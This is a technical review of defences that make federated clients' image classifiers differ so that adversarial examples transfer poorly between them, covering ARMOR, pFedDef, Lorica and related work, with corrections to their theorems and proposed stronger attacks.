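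The team attributes the weaker CIFAR-10 results to the general difficulty of adversarial training on that dataset. It cites Mądry and colleagues, whose single adversarially trained models had a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. The experiments do not compare ARMOR with one such model shared by all clients, but the cited figures allow a comparison. On MNIST, white-box attacks on the single model succeeded 10.7% of the time, less often than transferred attacks did against ARMOR. On CIFAR-10, the single model's robust accuracy was also higher than the estimated 38% for ARMOR under transferred attacks, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%.

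This does not prove that one shared model would be better, because Mądry and colleagues trained on all the data in one place and used different networks. Federated learning with lopsided data is harder, and accuracy in ARMOR's experiments was only about 72% on CIFAR-10 before any defence. The team compared ARMOR only with an undefended model, although the paper discusses existing methods for adversarial training in federated learning. Without a comparison with those methods, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from giving clients different models and how much from adversarial training itself.

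The main MNIST result is also slightly favourable. The team tried five combinations of λ, η and p for each number of clients, but the main table includes only one of them. For 35 clients, the chosen combination had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest AATR. The other four had attack success rates between 15.74% and 18.60%. The tables give one figure per setting and do not show how much results vary between runs.

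### How much the reference models contribute

To separate the two sources of difference, the team also trained copies on different adversarial examples without the comparison to a reference. The results below are percentages for 50 clients on MNIST.

| Training of each copy | Accuracy | Attack success rate | AATR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different adversarial examples only | 95.56 | 49.10 | 52.29 |
| With references, λ = 500, p = 0.1 | 91.35 | 18.72 | 23.17 |
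| With references, λ = 350, p = 0.2 | 87.07 | 14.60 | 18.88 |

With different adversarial examples alone, about half of all attacks still work. Adding the references cuts the AATR by a further 29 points and lowers accuracy by 4.2 points. Increasing the average weight of the comparison (λ multiplied by p) from 50 in the second row to 70 in the third is a worse trade-off, since it lowers both accuracy and the AATR by another 4.3 points. Raising η from 0.25 to 0.35 made little difference.

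The weak effect of the adversarial examples is plausible because all copies start from the same parameters and all the examples are correctly labeled and generated by running PGD on the same global model. Each copy therefore learns much the same thing from slightly different data.

It is less clear that the references work because they differ from client to client. Imitating any reference, even a shared one, might make a copy less vulnerable to transferred attacks. Giving every client the same reference would test this. If transfer fell almost as much as it does with different references, variety among them would matter little. The published experiments do not include this test, or one that uses the references without adversarial examples.

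### Whether protection grows with the number of clients

The team reports that ARMOR protects better as clients are added, since the AATR on MNIST falls from 28.82% with 10 clients to 18.88% with 50. They attribute this to more varied references. However, the attack success rate hardly changes over the same range, and the main table uses different values of λ, η and p for different numbers of clients.

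The settings in the next table are fixed at λ = 600, η = 0.25 and p = 0.1, and all figures are percentages for MNIST. The last column is a recalculation that assumes the published average mistakenly included the attacker's own copy, which every example fools.

| Clients | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Published AATR | AATR without the attacker's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.13 | 15.29 | 27.66 | 19.6 |
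| 20 | 90.86 | 17.06 | 24.50 | 20.5 |
| 30 | 88.53 | 14.12 | 19.98 | 17.2 |
| 40 | 89.11 | 14.57 | 19.47 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 88.13 | 16.02 | 20.52 | 18.9 |

The attack success rate shows no downward trend, and the AATR shows almost none once the attacker's copy is removed. The definition already excludes this copy, so the recalculation relies on a guess that the team included it in the published figures. Two observations support this guess. First, the published AATR is higher than the attack success rate in every row with ARMOR. This is impossible under the definitions, so the team must have calculated at least one of the measures differently from its definition. Second, for copies trained without references, the published AATR falls from 56.04% with 10 clients to 52.29% with 50, while the recalculated figure stays between 50.8% and 52.6% for all nine system sizes. The guess does not explain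 the whole gap between the two measures, so there may be another discrepancy.

When the number of clients rose from 10 to 20 with λ = 500, attack success fell from 31.64% to 20.15%, but accuracy also fell by two points. Attack success stayed near 20% with more clients.

The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Two randomly chosen references share, on average, a proportion η of their members, whether the system has 10 clients or 50. In a larger system each reference averages more local models, and averages over more models usually lie closer together, so if anything we would expect the references to become more alike.

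### The theorem about transfer rates

*ARMOR* also offers a mathematical argument that large systems are safe. It treats each client's model as a linear classifier with weights $w_j = w + \beta_j$, where $w$ is common to everyone and the $\beta_j$ are independent random changes of at least a certain size. An adversarial example that works on the attacker's copy fails on any other copy with probability γ, so it fools each of them with probability 1 − γ. The theorem then states that, for any transfer rate θ,

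$$\Pr[\mathrm{ATR} \ge \theta] \le (1-\gamma)^{\theta(K-1)}$$

As K grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. The team concludes that the chance of reaching any transfer rate above zero approaches zero as the number of clients grows.

If an attack succeeds on each client independently with probability 1 − γ, then $(1-\gamma)^{\theta(K-1)}$ is the probability that it succeeds on every client in one particular group of θ(K − 1). The theorem instead requires the probability that it succeeds on every client in at least one group of that size or larger, and there are usually a great many such groups.

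Three other clients are enough to see the error. Suppose an example fools each of them with probability 0.2. The chance that it fools at least a third of them, meaning at least one, is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. The formula gives 0.2, which is the chance that it fools one client chosen in advance. The correct expression adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which enough clients can fall:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{ATR} \ge \theta] = \sum_{i \ge \theta(K-1)} \binom{K-1}{i}(1-\gamma)^{i}\,\gamma^{\,K-1-i}$$

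In a system of 35 clients, with the same probability of 0.2, the theorem gives a probability of about 0.004 that an attack fools at least 10% of the other 34. Ten per cent of 34 is 3.4, so the attack has to fool at least four clients, and the correct probability of that is 0.93.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the average transfer rate would be 20% however many clients there are. Adding clients only brings the share fooled by any one example closer to that average, as the share of heads settles near one half over many coin tosses. In a very large system, an example would almost certainly fool between 10% and 30% of clients. Adding clients therefore makes it less likely that an example fools far more than 20% of them. With 34 other clients, the chance of fooling at least half is about 0.0001.

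The team's measurements contradict the published bound. With 40 clients on MNIST and an AATR of 19.47%, the team reports that 45% of the adversarial examples had a transfer rate of 10% or less, so the other 55% fooled more than 10% of the clients. If we use the AATR as the probability of fooling a client, at most about 0.2% of examples should do this under the bound. The paper nonetheless describes the measurements as agreeing with the theorem.

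### Why the copies do not fail independently

The corrected formula still assumes that an adversarial example fools each client independently. The measurements for 40 clients do not fit the simplest version of this assumption, in which every example has the same chance of fooling every client. If that chance were 19.47%, about 4% of examples would have a transfer rate of 10% or less, and about 6% would have a rate above 30%. The measured shares were 45% and 25%, which means that some altered images fool almost no clients while others fool a large part of the system.

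This spread could arise because some images are easier to attack than others, or because groups of copies share weaknesses. Either way, the average understates the risk from an attacker who can pick the most effective examples. The team argues that the attacker cannot tell which ones will transfer, since the other clients classify the original versions of the attacker's images about as accurately as random images. The two accuracies differ by no more than about six points on MNIST, but by 14 to 16 points on CIFAR-10. More importantly, accuracy on the originals does not measure how well an attack transfers. An attacker could train several surrogates and keep the examples that fool most of them.

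The proof also wrongly assumes that the differences between each victim's weights and the attacker's are independent of one another, when they all contain the attacker's own random change, $\beta_0$. Taking the attacker's copy as given would fix this, since the victims' own changes can still be independent. But ARMOR does not produce independent changes, because the references average overlapping subsets of the same local models, and the adversarial examples all come from one global model and one pool of public images.

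Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, give a further reason to expect shared failures. They assume that the loss on any input changes by at most a constant ι times the distance between two models' parameters:

$$|L(w_A, x', y) - L(w_V, x', y)| \le \iota\,\lVert w_A - w_V\rVert$$

Here $x'$ is an adversarial example with correct label $y$, $w_A$ is the attacker's model, and $w_V$ is the victim's model. If ι is 2, the models are 0.1 apart, and the example has a loss of 3.0 on the attacker's model, then its loss on the victim's model is at least 2.8. The victim's model therefore gives the correct class a probability of at most 6%, so with ten classes it must misclassify the image.

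Every ARMOR copy starts as the global model and gets only some extra training on a small set of public images, so the copies may well stay close enough for this to matter. The team does not report the distances between them. In a deep network, ι may also be so large that the inequality allows almost any difference in loss. Xiong and colleagues then bound the distance between clients' models by how much the class frequencies in their data differ. In ARMOR, those differences can affect a client's final copy only through the shared global model and the reference.

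One step of the proof uses a result from *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), which derives upper limits on how robust any classifier can be, assuming that a smooth generative model produces the data. Smooth roughly means that small changes to the model's inputs lead to small changes in the images. The Beihang team applies such a limit to the adversarial example. They argue that if no classifier is very robust around any input, a modest change to the weights will often change the wrong answer back to the right one.

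The limit concerns the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, which an attacker has to search for. ARMOR does not search for its changes to the weights in this way, so they may need to be much larger to have the same effect. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that some adversarial perturbations transfer well between different classifiers that make few errors. ARMOR aims to give its clients such classifiers, so this result suggests that some attacks may still transfer between clients.

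### Attacks that the experiments leave out

Under the threat model, the attacker knows the parameters of the global model, but the team reports no attack crafted on that model. Every client receives the global model at the start of the last round and can save it. That version is only one round of averaging behind the one that the server turns into copies.

In the theorem's linear model, the global model is a better surrogate than the attacker's own copy when the copies differ a great deal. Suppose the common weights $w$ have length 1, and the random changes $\beta_j$ have length 2 and are perpendicular to $w$ and to one another. An attack of size ε along the attacker's own weights lowers another client's score for the correct class by about 0.45ε. An attack of the same size along $w$ lowers every client's score by ε, because each $\beta_j$ is perpendicular to $w$.

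Real ARMOR copies might resist this attack better than the linear model suggests, because the server trained them on PGD examples made from the global model. However, that training used few images, and the cosine term pulls the copies towards references that had no adversarial training. An attacker could also craft examples that fool both the global model and the attacker's own copy. Only an experiment could show how well the copies resist either attack.

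Attackers could go further by imitating the defence. They know the global model and have some training data, and the server's extra images come from a public dataset. They could make dozens of different copies of the model, as ARMOR does, and search for perturbations that fool most of them. They would not have the other clients' local models, so they would have to substitute their own. This would be an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, and the team did not try one.

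The team also did not vary the strength of the attack, and it reports no results for more PGD steps, random restarts, or methods such as momentum that make attacks transfer better. The low AATR may therefore partly reflect a weak attacker.

All the experiments assume a single malicious client, so they do not cover collusion, in which several clients combine their copies. In the linear example, colluders can average their weights, which partly cancels out the random changes. One attacker lowers a victim's score by 0.45ε, but four colluders lower it by 0.71ε and sixteen by 0.89ε, close to what they would achieve with $w$ itself. Averaging might also work on real ARMOR copies, because they all start from the same parameters.

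### Earlier work on the same idea

The team submitted its article in January 2023 and wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had studied countermeasures against adversarial attacks by malicious clients inside a federated system. Kim and colleagues had already posted a study of such attacks in September 2022, together with a defence, pFedDef, which combines adversarial training with models adapted to each client's data. They also tested attacks with more PGD steps and attacks by up to three cooperating clients.

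The broader idea of giving out different models is older still. In February 2021, Abdelnabi and Fritz proposed separately deployed models with low transfer, and their threat model already included an attacker who holds several of the models. Zhang and colleagues, a different group despite the shared surname, first posted their method for giving each buyer a different copy in November 2021, with a preliminary test of collusion. *ARMOR* cites none of the three papers. It makes the narrower claim of being the first to define differential model robustness formally for federated learning, which is compatible with all three. Its most distinctive technical step is to use averages of random groups of clients as training targets.

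## Different models through personalised federated learning

ARMOR's server makes the copies different after the clients have finished training. In personalised federated learning, the clients train together, but their models differ because each is fitted to the kind of data its client holds. Researchers developed these methods to improve accuracy when clients' data differ. Kim and colleagues use them as a defence against internal attacks.

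### How FedEM mixes shared components

Their defence, pFedDef, builds on FedEM, a method that Marfoq and colleagues published in 2021. FedEM assumes that every client's data come from the same few underlying distributions, but in different proportions. One distribution might be photographs of city streets, for example, and another photographs of mountains. The clients jointly train one component model for each of the M distributions, and client c's own model is a weighted sum of the components' outputs:

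$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{c,m}\, h_{\theta_m}(x)$$

The weight $\pi_{c,m}$ is the share of client c's data that comes from distribution m, so each client's weights add up to 1.

Nobody knows the weights or the distributions in advance, so each client estimates them in two alternating steps. In the first step, it calculates the probability that each of its images came from each distribution. It multiplies each component's current weight by the probability that component gives the image's correct label, then scales the results to add up to 1. In the second step, it sets each weight to the average of the corresponding probabilities over all its images. It also trains every component, counting each image in proportion to the probability that it came from that component's distribution. The server then averages each component across the clients and sends the averages back.

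Suppose a client's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three components assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 to an image's correct label. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45, 0.06 and 0.04, which become 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07 when scaled to sum to 1. The image therefore mostly trains the first component.

Different weights can stop an attack from transferring. Suppose the attacker's model weights its three components 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the victim's model weights the same components 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Given an altered image, the components assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7 to the correct class. The attacker's model then gives that class a probability of 0.24, but the victim's model gives it 0.80 and classifies the image correctly.

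### Sharing the work of adversarial training

pFedDef adds adversarial training to FedEM. Every few rounds, each client runs PGD on its current model, alters a share of its training images and keeps their correct labels. FedEM then continues as before on the mixture of clean and altered images.

PGD takes a lot of computation, and some devices can't afford much of it. Let G be the share of images that the system as a whole should alter, and $R_c$ the largest share that client c can manage. A second algorithm, which Kim and colleagues call robustness propagation, chooses each client's actual share $F_c$ to minimise

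$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\,\sum_{c} F_c\,|D_c|\,\pi_{c,m} \;-\; G\sum_{c}|D_c|\,\pi_{c,m}\right| \qquad\text{with } F_c \le R_c$$

where $|D_c|$ is the number of images that client c holds. For each distribution, the first sum estimates how many adversarial examples the clients make, and the second is how many they should make. The published formula has $|D|$ in the second sum, apparently by mistake, since the target would be out of reach if this meant the data of the whole system.

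Each client starts with a share of G, or of $R_c$ if that is lower. The algorithm then takes clients with spare capacity in random order and raises their shares in small steps. It stops raising a client's share when that client reaches its limit or the total gap no longer shrinks.

For example, suppose G is 0.5 and three clients hold 100 images each. Clients A and B draw 80% of their images from the first distribution and 20% from the second, while client C draws 10% from the first and 90% from the second. A cannot make any adversarial examples. If B and C each alter half their images, the system has 45 adversarial examples from the first distribution, where it needs 85, and 55 from the second, where it needs 65. If B also alters its other 50 images, it adds 40 from the first and 10 from the second, which meets both targets. A then benefits because it relies mainly on the same component as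 B.

Kim and colleagues tested this with some clients that could alter up to 70% of their images and others that could alter none. Propagation raised robust accuracy most when few clients had spare capacity, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. However, the calculation needs every client's weights, which reveal something about that client's data and are useful to an attacker.

### Accuracy under internal and external attack

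The CIFAR-10 experiment in which federated averaging failed against internal attacks also covered FedEM and pFedDef. The 40 clients trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, for 150 rounds. FedEM and pFedDef used three components, and the adversarial training methods altered half the images. Every client attacked every other client with ten steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 4.5. In the external attacks, an outsider used a separately trained federated model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

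| Training method | Clean images | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Each client alone | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| FedEM | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Federated averaging with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Each client alone with adversarial training | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| pFedDef | 66 | 48 | 62 |

Kim and colleagues claim that pFedDef is at least 60% more robust to internal attacks than federated adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, pFedDef keeps 48% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 30% for federated adversarial training, but it loses 14 percentage points of clean accuracy. Personalisation without adversarial training gives little protection, since FedEM keeps only 13% accuracy. The 48% is an average over clients, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so some clients are considerably less safe than others.

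The loss of clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. In the next table, CelebA contains celebrity photographs to sort into 16 classes, and Fake News contains articles to classify as real or fake.

| Dataset | Federated adversarial training: clean | Internal attack | pFedDef: clean | Internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 | 66 | 48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37 | 7 | 35 | 16 |
| CelebA | 78 | 18 | 78 | 35 |
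| Fake News | 61 | 0 | 79 | 52 |

On Fake News, pFedDef was more accurate both on clean articles and under internal attack, but clients who did adversarial training alone came close, with 79% and 48% accuracy respectively. On CIFAR-10, much of the lost accuracy seems to come from FedEM itself, which was 17 points less accurate than federated averaging even without adversarial training. This is odd because FedEM is meant to fit each client's data better, and it did improve accuracy by three points on both CelebA and CIFAR-100.

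Kim and colleagues measured a client's clean accuracy on its own images but its accuracy under internal attack on altered versions of the attacker's images. A personalised model may misclassify some of the attacker's images even before they are altered, so the internal figures may understate how well it resists the attack itself. The external figures probably overstate resistance, because the outsider's surrogate was an ordinary federated model, apparently without adversarial training, and attacks from such surrogates transfer poorly to adversarially trained victims. An outsider who trained the surrogate adversarially would probably do more damage than the 77% and 62% in the first table suggest.

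The attack was also fairly short. Under the published PGD formula, ten steps of size 0.01 move each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.1. The total change is at most 5.5 in the L2 norm, so the budget of 4.5 hardly limits the attack. When Kim and colleagues tried more steps, accuracy fell further for all the methods in which clients train together, but least for pFedDef.

### Whether the clients' models really differ more

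To explain the results, Kim and colleagues measured how different the clients' models were. The first measure, inter-boundary distance, is the one that Tramèr and colleagues used to compare decision boundaries. From an image $x$, move in a fixed direction $d$ until model $h$ changes its answer, and call the distance travelled $N_d(h,x)$. The inter-boundary distance between the models of clients c and c′ is

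$$I_d(h_c, h_{c'}, x) = \left|\,N_d(h_c,x) - N_d(h_{c'},x)\,\right|$$

If one model changes its answer after the input moves a distance of 2 and the other after 3, the inter-boundary distance is 1. In the "legitimate" version, the input moves towards the nearest image of another class, and in the "adversarial" version, it moves towards an adversarial example crafted on one of the models.

The second measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradients of the two models' losses at the same image. Despite its name, a lower value means the gradients are more closely aligned, and identical models score 0.

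| Training method | Legitimate distance | Adversarial distance | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| pFedDef | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Each client alone | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |
| Each client alone with adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

The adversarial distance is about seven times as large under pFedDef as under FedEM. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training combined with personalisation pushes the clients' models further apart. This seems to conflict with the evidence that adversarial training makes networks more alike.

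The conflict is weaker than it looks, because adversarial training is meant to move every model's boundary further from the image. Suppose two boundaries lie at distances of 2 and 3, and training multiplies both distances by seven, to 14 and 21. The inter-boundary distance rises from 1 to 7, although the second boundary is still one and a half times as far away as the first. An average inter-boundary distance of 32.7 also means that at least one of the two boundaries usually lies far outside the attacker's budget of 4.5. Transfer depends on whether the victim's boundary lies within the budget, which can't be determined from the difference between the two distances.

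The figures for clients who trained alone show the same problem. With adversarial training, their adversarial distance rose from 24.0 to 33.3, but their accuracy under internal attack fell from 33% to 28%.

Gradient alignment doesn't depend on the distance to the boundary, and it barely changed. The paper does not give a formula for it, but the values make sense as angles in radians. If so, the average angle between two clients' gradients was about 45 degrees under FedEM and 49 degrees under pFedDef. In the approximation by Demontis and colleagues, a transferred attack would then do about 71% as much damage as a white-box attack under FedEM, and 66% under pFedDef. So adversarial training seems to have had little effect on how closely the directions of these models' weaknesses align.

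Much of pFedDef's advantage over FedEM may therefore come from each model being individually harder to attack. Kim and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data differed. As the data became more alike, pFedDef's accuracy under internal attack rose, while FedEM's fell. If differences between clients were the main source of pFedDef's robustness, we would expect its accuracy to fall too.

pFedDef's advantage over federated adversarial training suggests that its models do differ, because both methods use the same kind of adversarial training. The published tables don't include white-box attacks on individual pFedDef models, which would help to separate the effect of these differences from that of adversarial training. If those models kept about 30% accuracy under white-box attack, as the shared model did, the other 18 points would come from differences between clients' models.

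Clients can also make their models differ through local tuning, which uses no components. Each client takes the finished shared model and trains it a little further on its own data. When Kim and colleagues did this after federated adversarial training, accuracy under internal attack rose with each round of tuning and reached levels similar to pFedDef's. Clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted to small datasets. Local tuning is the natural baseline for any more elaborate method because it needs only one model per client instead of three.

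### What one client knows about the others

Kim and colleagues tested collusion with three malicious clients, each holding data mainly from one of the three distributions. For each image, every attacker crafted a perturbation on its own model, and the group used the average of the three perturbations. Attacks on FedEM succeeded more often as more clients took part. pFedDef remained much more robust, and the researchers concluded that its adversarial training protects the whole range of possible mixtures.

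Averaging finished perturbations is a weak way to combine models. If three perturbations of size 4.5 are mutually perpendicular, their average has size 2.6, so the attackers use little more than half their budget. Each perturbation also keeps only a third of its strength in its own direction. A stronger attack would add up the three models' losses and follow the gradient of the total at every PGD step, to search for one perturbation that works on all three.

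The attacker may not need accomplices. FedEM's server sends the averaged components back to every client, so a malicious client receives all three. If clients use these components in their final models, the attacker lacks only the three weights the victim uses to combine them. These weights add up to 1, so the attacker has to guess only two numbers.

An attacking client may not need to guess the other clients' weights. Suppose an altered image makes every component give more than half its probability to the same wrong class. Any weighted average of these probabilities is also more than half, so every client misclassifies the image, whatever its weights. A single client could search for such images by running PGD on all three components together. Adversarial training would make them harder to find, but once the attacker had found one, different weights would offer no protection. Kim and colleagues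 did not report this attack, and their three-client experiment is not a substitute for a test of it.

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later system for large pre-trained models, also combines shared and private parts. It keeps the pre-trained network fixed and adds a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, to the network's inner layers. The clients share their adapters through the server, but each keeps its own classifier, the last part of the network, which turns the inner layers' output into an answer. An earlier version, called Sylva, appeared at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025.

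Training has two phases. In the first, each client adversarially trains its adapter and classifier, and the server averages the adapters, giving less weight to unusual ones. It also computes a separate average for each group of similar clients. A term in the training loss then pulls each client's adapter towards a blend of the overall average and its group's average. In the second phase, each client trains a few layers on clean images, choosing layers where this should improve clean accuracy without much loss of robustness.

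Adversarial training takes much less computation with the adapters. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized vision transformer, Qi and colleagues trained about 1 million parameters instead of 85 million. Robust accuracy was 62.1% and clean accuracy 69.4%, compared with 59.0% and 64.4% when they trained the whole network. For the full system, they report improvements over earlier methods of up to 35.3% in robustness and 55.0% in clean accuracy.

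These gains do not show that attacks fail to transfer between clients. The attackers in the threat model either know the victim's parameters or have only the public pre-trained network. A malicious client falls between the two because it has both the public network and the shared adapter. It could try to alter an image so that the shared layers respond as they would to an image of another class, which might fool many of the private classifiers at once. Lorica's loss also makes clients' adapters more similar, which helps clients learn from one another but works against the aim of making their models fail differently.

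### Whether different data are enough

Xiong and colleagues studied clients' models that differ only because the clients' data differ. They used FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises a client's model for moving away from the shared one. They attacked clients' local models, which had started the round as the same shared model and then trained separately.

Their theorem bounds how far apart two such models can get. With a correction explained below, the bound on the distance between the attacker's model $w_A$ and the victim's model $w_V$ is

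$$\lVert w_A - w_V \rVert \;\le\; \eta \left(\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left|\,p_V(c)-p_A(c)\,\right|\right) \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_{\max}$$

Here $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class c in the attacker's and the victim's data, C is the number of classes, η is the learning rate, and m is the number of training steps since the clients received the shared model. $G_{\max}$ is the largest gradient, and $b$ measures how much an existing difference grows or shrinks in one step.

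Suppose the attacker's images are half cats and half dogs, and the victim's are half dogs and half horses. The sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, ten steps, and $b$ and $G_{\max}$ both 1, the models are at most 0.1 apart. Both models start the next round from the same point again.

The published formula adds up the differences between class shares without taking their absolute values. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the differences always sum to zero, and the proof would imply that all clients have identical models. In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues used absolute values, as in the corrected formula.

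The corrected bound supports only half of their conclusion. It shows that clients with similar data end up with similar models, so attacks should transfer between them, but it doesn't show that clients with different data are safe, because an upper limit on the distance between two models doesn't force them to be far apart. In the experiments, larger differences in class shares correlated moderately with larger differences in loss on adversarial examples, with coefficients of a little over 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

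More importantly, the differences did not protect undefended clients. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and 100 steps, all four attacks tested reduced accuracy to below 1%, whether the clients' data were similar or lopsided. FedEM's clients, which also had different weights, did not do much better in the earlier experiment, with 13% accuracy under an attack of only ten steps.

Adversarial training gave worse results when the data was lopsided. The next table shows the accuracy (%) of federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under a plain iterative attack transferred from another client. WideResNet is a larger image network than VGG-11.

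| Network | Data | Clean images | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Similar | 93.5 | 84.2 |
| VGG-11 | Lopsided | 86.1 | 49.0 |
| WideResNet | Similar | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| WideResNet | Lopsided | 74.5 | 47.4 |

The harm that lopsided data did to adversarial training far outweighed any benefit from the greater difference between clients. Xiong and colleagues' defence adds a filter that learns to weaken the parts of an image that attacks exploit most. With lopsided data, this defence raised accuracy under attack to 53.6% for VGG-11 and 56.5% for WideResNet, still far below the figures for similar data.

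### Why studies disagree about federated learning

Li and colleagues found that federated models resist transfer attacks better than centrally trained ones. In *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, Fan and Chen (2026) report that common personalised methods are more vulnerable to such attacks than centralised training. The findings are compatible because the studies consider different attackers and victims.

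Li and colleagues attacked a single shared model. In their main comparison, attacks made on a centrally trained surrogate worked less often on the federated model than on another centrally trained one. Transfer to the federated model fell further when clients' data were more lopsided and when the server averaged more clients in each round. But these changes may mainly have made the federated model less like a centrally trained surrogate, since the transfer rate between two federated models was 99.8%.

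Attackers who took part in the training can exploit this. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had malicious clients behave normally during training and then pool their data to train a surrogate model. With 100 clients, data from seven were enough for a transfer rate of about 80% when the attackers added modified versions of their images and started from a pre-trained network. When attackers also imitated the federated procedure, the rate approached 99% as more of them took part.

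Fan and Chen's attacker is a client who uses its own personalised model to attack the others. This model resembles its victims' models because they were all trained jointly. An attacker who wants to fool a centrally trained model but cannot read its parameters has to train a surrogate from scratch, and it is usually a worse surrogate than the client's model. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, attacks from another client were more effective than attacks from an outsider. FedEM's accuracy was 13% under attack from another client and 21% under attack from an outsider, and pFedDef's was 48% and 62%.

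If the provider gives the centrally trained model to every user, a malicious user has white-box access to everyone else's model, as in federated averaging. Personalised models are likely to be safer in that case, but they may be less safe than a central model whose parameters stay hidden.

Fan and Chen propose a defence that adds random noise to the input, applies a penalty they call input-scaled trace regularisation, and trains the model to be more sensitive to changes in its parameters. This sensitivity fits the inequality used by Xiong and colleagues, in which two models' losses can differ by at most ι times the distance between their parameters. Greater sensitivity means a larger ι, so two clients' models could have similar parameters and still respond differently to the same attack.

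## Varying the attacks that each model is trained on

A trainer who controls the whole process can make the models differ by choosing the adversarial examples that each one trains on, whereas personalised federated learning relies on clients' data to do this. One model might train on images with faint changes throughout, and another on images with large changes to a few pixels. The trainer can also use the other models to craft one model's adversarial examples, so that that model learns to resist attacks that work on the others.

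### Conflicts between types of attack

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that robustness to one type of attack can rule out robustness to another. Its main example involves the L∞ and L1 norms. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so if an attacker changes three pixels by 8, −6 and 2 brightness levels, the L1 size is 16.

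In the example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with an average shifted towards the label by a small amount η, but thousands of them together predict the label reliably. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sign of their sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

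An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so that together they indicate the wrong class. This budget hardly changes the strong feature. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can't do much to the weak features, because shifting all of them by 0.04 would take an L1 budget of 400.

An input with label +1 after the L∞ attack has exactly the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the L1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1. A classifier that gets one right therefore gets the other wrong, so its average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove that there is a nearly identical conflict between L∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image, which can move the strong feature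 away from the position the classifier relies on.

This is discouraging for training one model to resist every attack, but encouraging for differential training. A classifier that uses only the strong feature and one that uses only the weak features have different weaknesses, so each attack fools only one classifier. An attacker who combines the two attacks still fools both.

### How models trained on one type fare against the others

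Tramèr and Boneh then trained models on single types of attack and tested them on several. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with every attack crafted on the model being tested. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever type works on each image. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, attacks could change an image by up to 0.3 in the L∞ norm, 10 in the L1 norm and 2 in the L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 4 brightness levels in the L∞ norm and 2,000 levels in the L1 norm, enough to turn about eight colour values from black to full brightness.

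| Dataset | Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean images | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | All three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
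| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | – | 61.1 |

On digits, L∞ training gives almost no protection against L1 and L2 attacks, and L1 or L2 training gives almost none against L∞ attacks. The protection from L1 and L2 training overlaps a good deal. On photographs, the model trained on L1 attacks keeps 53.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks, so the conflict is much weaker than in the mathematical example. By contrast, a CIFAR-10 model trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks.

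*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports similar gaps on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The study tested 32 attacks of five types, including elastic distortions and changes to JPEG compression. Models that resisted one type did not necessarily resist the others, and the researchers had to test a wide range of perturbation sizes to tell whether robustness carried over.

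Varying only the budget seems less promising. Every change that fits a small L∞ budget also fits a larger one, so two models trained on different L∞ budgets may differ only in how robust they are.

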